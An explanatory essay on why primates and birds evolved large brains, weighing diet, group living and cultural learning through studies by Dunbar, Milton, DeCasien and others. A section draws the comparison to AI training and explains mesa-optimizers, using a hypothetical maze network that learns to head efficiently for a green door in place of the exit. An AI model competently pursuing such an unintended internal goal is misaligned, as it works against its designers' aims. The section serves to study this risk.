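# Foraging, group living and the evolution of large brains, and what they suggest about learned optimization in AI training

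## What are the two explanations for large brains, and why are they compared with AI training?

Biologists have long disagreed about why some animals, especially monkeys, apes and humans, evolved brains much larger than expected for their body size. There are two main explanations. According to the ecological hypothesis, large brains evolved to handle challenges in the non-social environment, mainly finding and extracting food. According to the social hypothesis, they evolved for competing, cooperating and bonding with others of the same species. The cultural hypothesis draws on both, with large brains evolving to acquire and store knowledge, much of it learned from others.

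A similar question has arisen about artificial neural networks, the programs on which modern AI runs. Training can in principle produce a network that searches and plans internally, even though no programmer wrote a search into it. AI safety researchers want to know which training conditions would produce such a network. Two candidates are varied tasks and the presence of other agents, which resemble the biologists' competing explanations for large brains, foraging and group living. But how much we can learn about networks from animals depends on what each hypothesis claims and how biologists test it.

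### Why a large brain needs explaining

Dunbar (1998) reports in *The Social Brain Hypothesis* that the adult human brain makes up about 2% of body weight but consumes about 20% of energy intake, ten times the body's average per gram. Growing the brain also takes a lot of energy. The human brain stops growing by the age of ten, long before the body matures. In *Sizing up human brain evolution*, McElreath describes a proposal that the energy used for this early brain growth slows the growth of the rest of the body, so that children stay small, vulnerable and unproductive for longer. Other apes do not give brain growth such priority. Despite these demands, González-Forero and Gardner (2018) point out in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, the human brain has tripled in size since the australopithecines, the small-brained upright walkers that preceded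 our genus.

Dunbar insisted that although a large body or a rich diet may let an animal support a large brain, neither explains why the animal would be better off with one. A large brain must bring some benefit that makes up for the resources it uses, and the hypotheses differ over what that benefit is.

### Finding food

Clutton-Brock and Harvey (1980), in *Primates, brains and ecology*, made an early statistical case for the food explanation. They found that within primate families, leaf-eaters have smaller brains for their body size than fruit-eaters, and that brain size also varies with the area over which a species ranges. Deaner et al. (2000), in *Comparative tests of primate cognition*, explain that researchers usually treat diet and ranging area as proxies for the work of keeping track of food in space and time.

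The anthropologist Katharine Milton supplied a mechanism from her fieldwork on Barro Colorado Island in Panama. She compared two tree-dwelling monkeys of about the same size that eat almost nothing but plants. Howler monkeys rely on young leaves, and spider monkeys on ripe fruit. *Diet and Primate Evolution*, her article in Scientific American, describes feeding captive animals food that contained plastic markers. The markers began to emerge after about 20 hours in howlers and after only four in spider monkeys. The howler's longer, wider colon holds leaves while bacteria ferment the fibre, which may yield as much as 31% of the animal's daily energy. A spider monkey cannot live that way and has to keep finding fruit. It often visits five, ten or more fruiting trees in a day, while a howler uses one or two, and its brain weighs about twice as much as a howler's.

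Fruit trees in a tropical forest are scattered, but they stay in place and bear fruit in about the same season each year. Milton (1981) based her argument in *Distribution Patterns of Tropical Plant Foods as an Evolutionary Stimulus* on this predictability. A monkey that remembers where the trees are and when their fruit ripens can go straight to them instead of searching blindly, and the time and energy it saves make up for the energy its brain uses.

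Dunbar counted three versions of the ecological hypothesis. The first concerns fruit, as in Milton's argument. The second concerns mental maps, which must be bigger in species that range further. The third concerns extractive foraging, which means getting food that has to be opened, dug out or caught, such as termites in a mound or prey that hides. A closely related idea is the cognitive buffer hypothesis, which holds that large brains are favoured because flexible behaviour helps animals survive changeable conditions. Ashton, Thornton and Ridley (2018), in *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis*, cite the spider monkey as support for it because fruit is unpredictable. This is in tension with Milton's argument, which requires fruit to be predictable to an animal with a good memory. Milton's argument explains large brains by the need to store knowledge, while the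 cognitive buffer hypothesis explains them by the need to work out what to do when stored knowledge fails.

Another difficulty with the Panama monkeys is that spider monkeys, which have the harder diet, also have the more complicated social life, so comparing them with howlers cannot by itself separate the two explanations. Spider monkeys look for fruit in small parties whose membership keeps changing, and they call to one another about food over long distances, while howlers forage together as one unit. Milton herself noted that a larger brain would also help spider monkeys recognise members of their group and learn what the calls mean.

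### Living with others

In 1966, Alison Jolly suggested that intelligence might result from complex social life, although others had assumed the reverse. She had been studying lemurs that were highly social but seemed inept with objects.

Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, gave the fullest early statement of the idea. Apes in laboratories solve problems that require reasoning, but he knew of no field report of a wild ape using such reasoning to survive. He had spent two months watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains and thought they had the simplest life of any animal in the forest, with plentiful food and few predators. Chimpanzees do fish for termites with probes, but they learn to do so by trial and error or by copying others. Humphrey suspected that having many inherited techniques makes individual cleverness less necessary.

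Humphrey proposed that the reasoning was for dealing with other members of the group. The idea came to him while he was watching a colleague's caged monkeys, which lived in groups of eight or nine with nothing to handle or explore. He had been worrying about the effect on their minds, until he noticed an infant pestering its mother, two adolescents in a mock fight and a female trying to edge in on another's grooming, and saw that the monkeys had each other to occupy them. A social animal must work out the consequences of its own behaviour and the likely behaviour of others, from evidence that changes as a result of what it does. Humphrey compared this to chess. Each move may draw several replies, so planning ahead takes the form of a decision tree, with the present situation at its root and a branch for each line of play under consideration.

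Humphrey also explained why this process, which he called a ratchet, might reinforce itself. An animal's rivals belong to its own breeding population, so if outwitting them brings more offspring, the heritable traits behind that success spread. The next generation of rivals is then cleverer, and outwitting them takes more intelligence. Foraging for fruit also gives a monkey problems to solve, but they don't get harder because the monkey gets better at solving them.

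Most of this rested on observation and analogy, and Milton's fieldwork undercuts one of its premises, Humphrey's assumption that wild apes have easy lives. Milton had expected the same of howler monkeys, which had been considered idle since studies in the 1930s, but within weeks she was watching them repeatedly pass over promising foods in search of particular leaves. Plants defend themselves with fibre and toxins, and few supply every nutrient an animal needs.

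In 1988 Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten collected the founding papers in a book and gave the hypothesis its best-known name, Machiavellian intelligence. The name is a little misleading. Byrne (2018), in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*, explains that the hypothesis covers friendship, reconciliation and alliance as much as trickery, and that Machiavelli himself advised a prince to be kind and generous for as long as it benefited him. In one example of trickery, a young monkey that sees an adult at a good feeding spot may scream as if attacked; its high-ranking mother charges in, the adult leaves, and the young monkey eats. Byrne also concedes that nobody ever settled whether the hypothesis makes social life the main cause of intelligence, which one clear exception would refute, or one cause among several, which almost nothing would refute.

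Dunbar put the claim in measurable form in *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992). He proposed that the number of neurons in the neocortex, the outer part of the mammalian brain that researchers associate with reasoning, limits how many relationships an animal can keep track of at once. Species that live in larger groups should then have more neocortex, and his data on primates fitted that prediction. His later paper also argued against the ecological explanation, on the grounds that although termite fishing might explain the brains of chimpanzees, primates in general have larger brains than other mammals, including primates that eat ordinary leaves. But according to Milton, leaf-eating primates are choosy too, and pick the youngest leaves or the tips with the least fibre.

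### Learning from others

The cultural hypothesis starts from cases where animals learn ecological skills socially, as when a chimpanzee learns to fish for termites by watching its elders. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) sets out a version with three assumptions: larger brains need more energy, they can hold more useful knowledge, and this knowledge, whether about food, predators or rivals, helps an animal survive or leave more offspring. An animal can gain the knowledge by its own trial and error or learn it from others.

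Under narrow conditions, the process reinforces itself. As knowledge accumulates over generations, it favours brains that are better at learning from others and storing what they learn, and those brains let more knowledge accumulate. Unlike Humphrey's ratchet, this process doesn't require individuals to outwit each other. Muthukrishna and colleagues also treat group size as something that evolves along with brains and knowledge, whereas most social accounts start with animals that already live in groups for some outside reason, such as safety from predators.

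Copying alone would not make an animal good at new problems, so the hypothesis also needs selection for learning from others to improve the ability to learn alone. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) make this claim in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*. Dunbar and Shultz (2017) raise the main objection in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* They doubt that animals would take on the burdens of group living, which are especially heavy for primates, and those of a large brain merely to exchange information.

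### Comparing brains across species

Milton's two monkeys were the same size, which spared her a problem. An elephant's brain is far heavier than a monkey's, and most of the difference comes with the elephant's bulk. Biologists therefore work with relative brain size: brain size compared with what is expected for an animal of that body size. The best-known measure is Harry Jerison's encephalization quotient, or EQ. With both masses in grams, *Indices of comparative cognition* gives the formula as

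EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

The denominator is the expected brain mass. The exponent reflects how surface area grows with volume, so an animal with eight times the mass should have a brain four times as heavy.

González-Forero and Gardner give a woman's brain as about 1.3 kg and her body as about 50 kg. Raising 50,000 grams to the power 2/3 gives about 1,357, and multiplying by 0.12 gives an expected brain of 163 grams. Her EQ is 1,300 / 163, or about 8. If a chimpanzee has a brain of roughly 400 grams and, for simplicity, the same 50 kg body, its EQ is 400 / 163, or about 2.5. *Modified formulas for calculation of encephalization* lists 7.3 to 7.7 for humans and 2.2 to 2.5 for chimpanzees. Using a heavier human body would lower the human figure into the listed range.

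An EQ depends on the baseline used for expected brain size. González-Forero and Gardner describe the human brain as almost six times larger than expected, because they use a different baseline, under which a mammal of human size would have a brain of about 220 grams.

It is also doubtful that EQ measures intelligence. Suppose two species both have an EQ of 2, but one weighs 1 kg and the other 50 kg. The smaller has 12 grams more brain than expected for its body size, and the larger has 163 grams more. If thinking depends on the number of neurons, the two species differ greatly in their capacity for it despite having the same EQ. Byrne concludes that EQ is better read as a measure of the burden a brain places on the animal. A high value means that selection must have favoured a bigger brain strongly enough to outweigh that burden. Even that inference can fail, because body size evolves faster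 than brain size. Dunbar points to dwarf lineages, including marmosets and tamarins, whose bodies shrank faster than their brains, which raised their relative brain size without any brain growth.

A simple plot of relative brain size against diet or group size across many species is misleading, because species inherit traits from shared ancestors and so are not independent of one another. If ten species descend from an ancestor that ate leaves and had a small brain, ten others descend from an ancestor that ate fruit and had a large brain, and nothing has changed since, the plot will show a perfect association across twenty points. But diet and brain size diverged only once, between the two ancestors, and any other difference between those ancestors would fit the data equally well.

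A comparative study here means a statistical study of traits across species that allows for their shared ancestry. One common method, independent contrasts, replaces the species with the differences between neighbouring branches of the family tree. Twenty species yield nineteen differences. In the imaginary case, eighteen of them are zero, so the whole association depends on the remaining one. If fruit-eating had evolved many separate times, with a larger brain each time, the contrasts would show that too. Milton's howlers and spider monkeys provide only one contrast, so she also checked Jerison's figures for other primates and found the same tendency. Ancestry can even distort the line that defines relative brain size. When *The impact of locomotion on the brain evolution of squirrels* refitted that line to account for the family tree, the exponent was 0.57, compared with 0.67 in Jerison's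 formula.

Controlling for shared ancestry does not show whether large groups favour big brains or big brains make large groups possible. González-Forero and Gardner note that a correlation is compatible with both. McElreath compares the method to studying racing cars by correlating engine size with the car's mass and shape. The correlations would be real, but they would not explain the car's design without a model of how its parts constrain one another.

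### From brains to trained networks

A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a picture of a maze, into an output, such as a move. Training sets the weights. An algorithm runs the network, scores the result, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score, repeating this a huge number of times. In reinforcement learning, the score is a numerical reward that depends on the consequences of the network's actions in some environment. The algorithm makes actions that led to high reward more likely in similar situations.

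Suppose a network gets a reward whenever it steers a simulated mouse to the exit of a maze, and after training it does this reliably. Several quite different processes inside the network could produce this behavior.

The network may have stored a route, such as left, left, straight on, right. If one wall is moved, the mouse runs into a dead end. Or the network may apply a reactive rule, which links what the mouse meets now to what it does next, such as always keeping a wall on the right. That rule works in mazes the network has never encountered, as long as the walls all join up, but it doesn't compare routes and often takes the mouse the long way round. Or the network may form some internal representation of the maze, trace several routes through it, compare their lengths and send the mouse down the shortest.

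Only the search over routes is learned optimization, computation inside a trained network that compares possible actions or solutions against some internal criterion and picks among them. AI safety researchers call a network that does this a mesa-optimizer. The prefix, from a Greek word for "within", distinguishes it from the training algorithm, which is also an optimizer. The training algorithm searches over weights, while the mesa-optimizer searches over routes and can continue after training ends.

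Behaviour is a poor guide to which of these a network contains. In a maze where the right-hand wall happens to follow the shortest path, all three networks make identical moves. A network that succeeds in new mazes can't be relying on a stored route, but it could still be using the reactive rule.

The distinction matters for safety because a mesa-optimizer can competently pursue an internal criterion its designers never intended. If every maze in training had a green door at its exit, a network might learn to search for the shortest path to a green door. If the green door were then somewhere else, the mouse would take an efficient route to it, past the exit. A network with a stored route would also fail in a new maze, but by taking wrong turns rather than by heading efficiently to the wrong place.

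The question about AI is whether a network is more likely to become a mesa-optimizer because its tasks vary or because it trains among other agents. The argument for variety is roughly that memorizing a route doesn't help if the maze is different every time. The argument for other agents is close to Humphrey's. His decision tree was a conjecture about monkeys, but it could also describe a chess program, where fixed responses that have worked so far stop working as the opponent adapts.

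Applying the animal evidence to learned optimization requires a link between brain size and flexible planning, because the comparative studies measure how much brain a species has, while learned optimization is a particular kind of computation. Among the authors discussed above, only Humphrey proposes that selection favoured planning itself. Most of the other mechanisms do not mention it. Milton's monkeys need to remember trees, Dunbar's need to keep track of relationships, and Muthukrishna and colleagues' learners need to store information. In the terms of the maze, a bigger brain might simply hold more routes. Byrne, a founder of the Machiavellian school, thinks that good memory, good perception and fast learning can account for most of the social complexity found in animals. The young monkey that screamed for its mother need not have planned anything; it may once have screamed in earnest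 and noticed that the food was left for it. Ashton and colleagues also observe that biologists still argue over whether gross brain size is a useful guide to cognition at all.

The other inference is from evolution to training. Both processes keep what scores well, but natural selection changes genes, which build a brain that does much of its learning within a lifetime, whereas training directly adjusts the weights that produce the behaviour. Brain tissue also uses energy continuously, and selection can reduce that use by shrinking the brain. Engineers usually fix a network's size before training starts, so a harder environment can change what the network computes but cannot make it grow.

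## Among primates, does diet or group living better predict brain size?

Diet and group living tend to predict different measurements of primate brains. Leaf-eating primates have small brains for their body size, while primates that live in large groups have a large neocortex compared with the rest of the brain. Since the 1990s, researchers have disagreed about which measurement matters and whether either correlation explains why large brains evolved.

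### Group size and the neocortex

In 1992, Dunbar tested the two hypotheses using the neocortex ratio, which is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. He chose it partly because the neocortex makes up 50% to 80% of a primate's brain and accounts for most of the brain's expansion. He also distrusted body size as a baseline because it evolves faster than brain size.

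Dunbar (1993), in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, gives the resulting equation for 36 primate genera (a genus is a group of closely related species):

log N = 0.093 + 3.389 log C

N is the mean group size, C is the neocortex ratio, and the logarithms are to base 10. On this logarithmic scale, the neocortex ratio accounts for 76% of the variation in group size. Predicted group size rises steeply, from 13 animals at a ratio of 2 to 51 at a ratio of 3. The human ratio, 4.1, gives 148, the source of the popular figure of 150 relationships per person. That prediction is uncertain, because the human ratio is about 50% higher than any other primate's and the 95% confidence limits run from 100 to 231.

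Dunbar also tested ecological predictors: the percentage of fruit in the diet, home range size adjusted for body weight, and a four-step ranking of how much extraction the diet requires. The neocortex ratio did not correlate with any of them.

In his 1998 paper, Dunbar repeated the group-size test on 24 species of monkeys and apes, including humans, using independent contrasts to allow for shared ancestry. The neocortex ratio still predicted group size, but it now accounted for about 40% of the variation. Some of that drop may come from leaving lemurs and their relatives out of the second test. Eight other brain measures, including relative brain size, added nothing to the prediction once the neocortex ratio was included. The case for the social hypothesis was therefore much stronger on the neocortex ratio than on the other measures.

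The equation predicts group size from brain size, although the hypothesis is that group living caused large brains to evolve. Dunbar argued that the neocortex limits group size in living animals, but that over evolutionary time a habitat that requires larger groups favours a larger neocortex. So the environment matters even in the social hypothesis, because it is the reason animals live in groups.

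### Diet and the whole brain

The main challenge to Dunbar's result began when Alex DeCasien, then a doctoral student at New York University, came across two studies of mating systems that disagreed, as she describes in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*. *Sexual Selection and the Evolution of Brain Size in Primates* (Schillaci 2006) found the largest relative brain sizes in monogamous species, while Shultz and Dunbar (2007) found them in species where several males and several females breed in the same group. Both results were presented as support for the social hypothesis. One could argue that it is harder to manage many partners or to maintain a lasting bond with one, and the hypothesis did not specify in advance which mating system should count as more complex.

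DeCasien, Williams and Higham revisited the question in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017). They used more than 140 species, over three times as many as earlier studies, according to the university's press release, *Why are primates big-brained?* (2017). They compared whole-brain size across species, controlling for body size and shared ancestry. They sorted diets into four categories: leaves, fruit, both, and diets that include animal protein. They measured social life by group size, social system and mating system.

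Diet predicted brain size, but none of the social measures did. Species that eat fruit, or fruit and leaves, had significantly larger brains than leaf-eaters of the same body size. Omnivores also had larger brains than leaf-eaters, but by a smaller margin. The researchers warned that these differences between species don't imply that individuals who eat more fruit have bigger brains than others of their species.

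Dunbar objected on two main grounds in Smithsonian Magazine's *What really made primate brains so big*. He repeated his argument that diet only permits a large brain, and said it was therefore a mistake to treat diet and social life as rival causes. DeCasien agreed that richer food merely permits a bigger brain, but thought bigger brains were useful because fruit is hard to find. This dispute is about how to interpret the correlation between diet and brain size, and doesn't challenge the correlation itself. Dunbar also objected that the team should have measured the neocortex instead of the whole brain, which could change the result. Robert Barton, an evolutionary anthropologist at Durham University, was closer to DeCasien's view. He saw little or no sign of a social effect in the large datasets, though he was reluctant to credit any particular food.

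Part of the disagreement may come from the statistics. An ordinary regression compares species as they are now: given what this species eats and how it lives, how big is its brain? But a lineage that changed its diet recently may still have the brain that suited its old one. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both diet and sociality affect primate brain-size evolution*, used models that allow for this delay. In such a model each way of life has an optimal brain size, and brain size moves towards it over time:

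change in brain size = −α × (brain size − optimum) × time step + random change

The optimum depends on the species' diet and social life. The number α measures how strongly a lineage is pulled towards it, and ln 2 / α is the half-life, the time a lineage takes on average to cover half the distance to a new optimum.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a switch from leaves to fruit raises the optimum from 100 grams to 120, and that the half-life is 5 million years. A lineage that switched 5 million years ago will have a brain of about 110 grams, and one that switched 10 million years ago about 115. A regression on the living species would estimate the effect of fruit at 10 to 15 grams, although the optimum moved by 20. The model estimates the half-life and the shift in the optimum together. Related species may have similar brains because they inherited them or because they have long eaten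 the same food, so a method that simply subtracts the resemblance between relatives may also subtract part of the effect of diet. The model helps with this problem too.

With this approach, and the largest sample of primate brain and body sizes then available, Grabowski and colleagues found that both factors mattered, and their summary gave neither priority. Shifts from simple to more complex social life led to relatively larger brains, and shifts towards eating more leaves led to relatively smaller ones. DeCasien's team had asked why eating fruit requires a large brain, but Grabowski and colleagues attributed the effect of diet to leaves, which take so much digesting that a leaf-eater may have less energy to spare for its brain.

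The two effects run in opposite directions in a leaf-eating species that lives in large groups, so its brain size may look unremarkable. An analysis that measures either factor badly could miss the other's effect in such species.

### Neocortex or whole brain?

Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, defended the social hypothesis by responding to the objection about brain measures. They collected 44 published studies of primate brain evolution and counted how often each kind of trait had a statistically significant relationship with each brain measure.

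| Brain measure | Social traits | Ecological traits | Cognition and innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neocortex ratio | 6 of 6 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 6 |
| Neocortex volume | 4 of 6 | no analyses | 8 of 8 |
| Whole-brain volume | 3 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 8 of 9 |
| Relative brain size | 7 of 15 | leaf-eating 6 of 7; fruit 1 of 2; home range 1 of 5 | 3 of 9 |

On these figures, DeCasien and Dunbar could both be right about the measure each used, since leaf-eating goes with small relative brain size and social traits go with the neocortex ratio. Shultz and Dunbar argue that the neocortex ratio and absolute volume are better guides to why brains evolved as they did, because they also track how well species do in cognitive tests. In their view, correcting for body size changes the question from how much information a brain can process to whether it is larger than expected for the animal's body. The drawback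 of not correcting is that large animals differ from small ones in many ways besides their brains.

The table is also less decisive than it looks. Researchers are more likely to report a significant result than a null one. Several cells hold very few analyses, and the one that would show whether diet predicts neocortex volume is empty. The studies are not independent, as Shultz and Dunbar acknowledge. Most of Dunbar's work on the neocortex, from 1992 to 2026, relies on the brain volumes that Heinz Stephan and two colleagues published in 1981, so the six positive results out of six may partly repeat a single finding.

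Shultz and Dunbar then ran a path analysis, a method for estimating how correlated variables depend on one another. For each variable, they searched for the combination of the others that best predicted it, allowing for ancestry. The best predictors of whole-brain size were body size, group size and fruit-eating. That agrees more with Grabowski and colleagues than with DeCasien's team, whose diet data Shultz and Dunbar had rejected as inconsistent with other published figures.

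In an analysis that separated the neocortex from the rest of the brain, larger groups were associated with a larger neocortex, and fruit-eating with greater size in the rest of the brain. This is the strongest evidence that diet and group living acted on different parts of the brain. But the method links two variables whenever one helps to predict the other. Group size and neocortex size each help to predict the other, so the method cannot show which changed first.

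The neocortex ratio compares the neocortex with the rest of the brain, including the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. Dunbar (2025), in *What relative neocortex size tells us about social evolution*, points out that the cerebellum is large compared with the neocortex in primates that leap between trees or swing beneath branches, such as gibbons and spider monkeys, and small in ground-living monkeys such as baboons. A species can therefore have a low neocortex ratio because of how it moves. Ground-living monkeys also tend to live in larger groups, which Dunbar explains as a defence against predators. Group size and neocortex ratio may be correlated partly because these monkeys need less cerebellum for climbing.

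The 2025 preprint contains a more awkward result for the social hypothesis. Dunbar compared each species' neocortex size with what is usual for its total brain size. Across 45 data points, this measure accounted for only about 10% of the variation in group size, whereas the neocortex ratio accounted for 76% in the 1990s. Among primates, the neocortex takes up a growing share of the brain as brains get larger, so the ratio largely reflects total brain size. Much of the correlation between neocortex ratio and group size may therefore just reflect that primates with bigger brains live in bigger groups.

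Dunbar takes the weak fit as a sign that several separate relationships are mixed together. He sorted the species into four clusters by their distance from a line fitted through the data. The clusters had mean group sizes of 34.9, 17.4, 9.0 and 3.2, which he interprets as steps in social evolution, each requiring new ways of holding a group together. But species far above the line have larger groups than it predicts, so sorting by distance from the line will tend to separate large groups from small ones whether or not neocortex size is related to group size. Dunbar also did not correct for shared ancestry, arguing that it has little influence on primate group size and that correcting for it would blur the steps.

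### Two regions involved in planning and social thought

The neocortex supports abilities from vision to planning, so even a solid correlation with its total volume would not show which abilities evolution favoured. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging* (Bouret, Paradis and colleagues, 2024) focuses on two regions at the front of the brain. The frontal pole is involved in metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and seems to help in understanding what others think. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC) supports working memory and planning.

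Bouret and colleagues measured both regions on 31 brain scans from 16 species, including humans, and tested combinations of 11 variables as predictors. The same three variables gave the best model for the whole brain and for each region: body mass, the distance a species travels in a day, and population density. They treat daily travel as a measure of how hard foraging is, and population density as a measure of how demanding social life is. They also tested group size and an index of diet quality, but neither was in the best model.

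The table gives standardised coefficients. A value of 0.42 means that when the predictor rises by one standard deviation, the logarithm of brain volume rises by 0.42 of a standard deviation.

| | Body mass | Daily travel | Population density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Frontal pole | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| DLPFC | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.30 (not significant) |

In unstandardised terms, each extra kilometre of daily travel is associated with a whole brain about 12% larger, and ten extra animals per square kilometre with one about 17% larger. The two effects are also close in standardised terms. Bouret and colleagues stress that the raw coefficient for travel is roughly ten times the one for density, but that comparison means little because one is per kilometre and the other per animal per square kilometre.

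Travel was a more dependable predictor than density. When the researchers reran the whole-brain model with one species left out each time, travel lost significance in one of the 16 runs and density lost it in four. For the DLPFC, density was significant in only two of the 16 runs.

Bouret and colleagues conclude that social pressure affected the frontal pole more than the DLPFC, which would fit laboratory findings about the two regions. If so, foraging contributed more than group living to the evolution of planning. The evidence for a difference between the regions is thin. Their raw coefficients for density differ by 0.005, with standard errors of 0.003 and 0.004. When the researchers defined the frontal pole more broadly, the effect of density there weakened. The volumes of the two regions and the whole brain are almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.99). Once the team included whole-brain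 volume in the models, none of the other variables had a significant effect, so the results for each region may just reflect the result for the whole brain.

### Which came first?

Knowing whether large groups or fruit-eating came before large brains would tell us more about causes than another correlation would. Shultz and Dunbar argue that group living came first. Stable groups appeared among primates when their ancestors became active by day, whereas tool use and extractive foraging are confined to a few lineages, most of them fairly recent. This is a fair argument against the idea that extractive foraging started the growth in brain size, but it doesn't address Milton's argument about remembering fruit trees, which involves no tools.

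Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, uses an old idea called brain lag to study the order of events. The idea is that bodies evolve faster than brains, so when a lineage grows larger, its brain should at first be too small for its body and then catch up. Robert Deaner and Charles Nunn had tested this by comparing pairs of living primates. The larger species should have a smaller brain than expected in recently separated pairs, but not in older ones. They found no such trend.

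Dunbar reanalyzed their data using newer, genetic estimates of when the species separated, and found the trend, with a correlation of 0.45. He then sorted the pairs into clusters, which raised the average correlation to 0.93, but he again sorted them by their distance from a fitted line, which makes a tight fit within each cluster much easier to get.

In many monkeys and apes, the brain grew past the expected size. Among more recently separated pairs, it reached that size after roughly 2 million years in one cluster and 8.6 million in another, then kept growing. Dunbar looked for correlates of this extra growth and found that differences in relative brain size between paired species correlated at 0.61 with differences in group size and at 0.42 with differences in the share of fruit in the diet. Deaner and Nunn had found no correlation with group size, and Dunbar attributes the different result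 to better field data.

To investigate causes, Dunbar tested the six possible orders in which brain size, body size and group size could have influenced one another. The only statistically significant order was the one in which larger groups led to larger brains, and larger brains to larger bodies, which use energy more efficiently. He infers that primates facing more predators gathered in larger groups, needed bigger brains to hold those groups together, and turned to fruit to meet the energy demand.

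The test does not establish that story, because it left diet out. If a change of diet encouraged both larger groups and larger brains, the same order could still be statistically significant. All the measurements also come from living animals, so the order is inferred from present-day differences. Fossils provide a real sequence for human ancestors. In Dunbar's figures, the australopithecines' brains follow the trend seen in other primates, and the steep rise begins with our own genus about 2.5 million years ago. But bones don't preserve group sizes, so this sequence doesn't explain why brains grew.

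### What the primate correlations support

The best-supported finding is that primates that eat leaves tend to have small brains for their body size. Clutton-Brock and Harvey reported this in 1980, and DeCasien and colleagues found it in a sample of more than 140 species. Grabowski and colleagues found it with a different kind of model, and defenders of the social hypothesis found it in six of the seven analyses they counted. The evidence that eating fruit favours large brains is weaker, because the data would look much the same if eating leaves only kept brains small.

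There is also evidence for group living. Its correlation with the neocortex ratio has held up for three decades, although on a small set of brains that studies have reused many times. Grabowski and colleagues also found an effect of social complexity on whole-brain size in a far larger sample. DeCasien's team did not, so the strength of the social effect remains uncertain, and estimates of it depend on the data and the model.

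It may be impossible to fully separate the effects of diet and group living on brain size, because the two are closely linked. Shultz and Dunbar note that members of larger groups face more competition for each patch of food, so they have to travel further each day and cover a wider range. Daily travel, which Bouret and colleagues count as ecological, is therefore partly a result of group living. Across 68 genera, Shultz and Dunbar also found that tool use, extractive foraging and innovation tend to occur in the same primates as deception, alliances and learning from others. Including both diet and group size in a regression does not show which of them explains the variation in brain size that they both predict.

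The primate evidence therefore counts against both Dunbar's 1992 claim that ecology does not predict brain size and DeCasien's 2017 claim that social life does not.

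## Do birds and other animals show the same pattern?

In primates, the demands of foraging and group living are hard to separate, but other animals combine them differently. Wading birds gather in flocks whose members come and go, bears forage alone, and most octopuses live alone and may eat one another. In most of these animals, brain size does not rise steadily with group size. Diet matters for brain size in some kinds of animals but not in others.

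### How birds forage and how they live

Hardie and Cooney (2022), in *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*, compared relative brain size across 1,886 bird species. They tested three ecological traits (diet, foraging technique and migration) and three social ones: the strength of the bond between mates, territoriality, and cooperative breeding, in which other adults help a pair raise its young. They also included developmental mode, which ranges from altricial (chicks hatch helpless and depend on their parents for food) to precocial (chicks, such as ducklings, can soon walk and feed themselves).

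The table shows how much the model's AIC worsened when Hardie and Cooney removed each trait. AIC measures how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. They counted a worsening of more than 2 units as evidence that a trait matters.

| Trait | Loss of support when removed | Variation explained | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental mode | 17.9 | 1.0% | precocial species have smaller brains |
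| Foraging technique | 15.3 | 1.3% | gleaners have larger brains than aerial hunters |
| Bond between mates | 13.0 | 0.9% | weakly bonded species have the smallest brains |
| Territoriality | 6.0 | 0.5% | strongly territorial species have larger brains |
| Cooperative breeding | 1.4 | 0.2% | no clear effect |
| Migration | 1.0 | 0.3% | no clear effect |
| Diet | −4.6 | 0.3% | no clear effect |

Foraging method predicted brain size in birds, but diet did not. With the other traits held constant, gleaners, which pick food off leaves or bark, had brains about 7% larger than birds that fly out from a perch to catch prey in the air. Dividing diets into finer categories gave similar results, so the effect of diet found in primates does not extend to birds in general.

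Hardie and Cooney suggest that some foraging techniques require more complex movements. If so, we can infer little about memory or planning from the result. The difference could lie in the cerebellum, which controls motor skills, or in the cerebral hemispheres, which help to combine sensation with movement. The cerebellum is usually less than 18% of a bird's brain, and most of the variation in relative brain size comes from the hemispheres, but we can't tell from whole-brain volumes which part is responsible.

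The social results mostly went against the social hypothesis. Species with weak or seasonal bonds had brains about 6% smaller than solitary species, whose mates part after courtship, and species with strong bonds did not differ significantly from solitary ones. Only territoriality had the predicted effect, with brains about 4% larger in species that defend a territory all year. Hardie and Cooney suggest that competition demands more of the brain than cooperation does. Male nightingales, for example, adjust how they defend a territory according to their past experience with an intruder. Woodpecker species that live in stable groups have smaller brains, perhaps because the members are usually relatives that cooperate. However, defending a territory may also require a good memory for places, so the ecological hypothesis would equally predict larger brains in territorial species.

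All these effects are small, and they vary among the 13 major groups of birds that Hardie and Cooney analysed separately. Foraging technique mattered in parrots and in woodpeckers and their relatives, and the bond between mates mattered in kingfishers and their relatives. No trait had a detectable effect in ducks and geese or in hawks and eagles. Some of these groups included only a few dozen species, too few to reveal a weak effect, and related species often live in such similar ways that there is little variation to analyse.

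### Is a pair bond harder to manage than a crowd?

The bird results are at odds with an influential revision of the social hypothesis. In *The evolution of the social brain*, Shultz and Dunbar (2007) compared primates with 86 species of carnivores, 69 of even-toed ungulates (hoofed mammals such as deer and antelopes), 135 of birds and 54 of bats. They tested whether group size predicted relative brain size in primates, carnivores and ungulates, and found that it did only in primates. Carnivores, ungulates and birds had larger brains if they formed pair bonds (mates stayed together beyond the mating season). Bats showed the same tendency, but it was not statistically significant. Among birds, species with long-term bonds also had larger brains than those that paired for a year.

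Shultz and Dunbar offered several reasons why living with one partner might be more mentally demanding than living in a large group. An animal in a loose flock can deal with each neighbour as they meet, and leave if things go badly. A bonded animal gives up other mating opportunities, so it needs to choose its partner well and guard against that partner mating elsewhere. The two also have to settle recurring conflicts over food, time and the care of young. If one needs to feed while the other needs to rest, they must coordinate or lose contact, and it helps if each can anticipate what the other will do.

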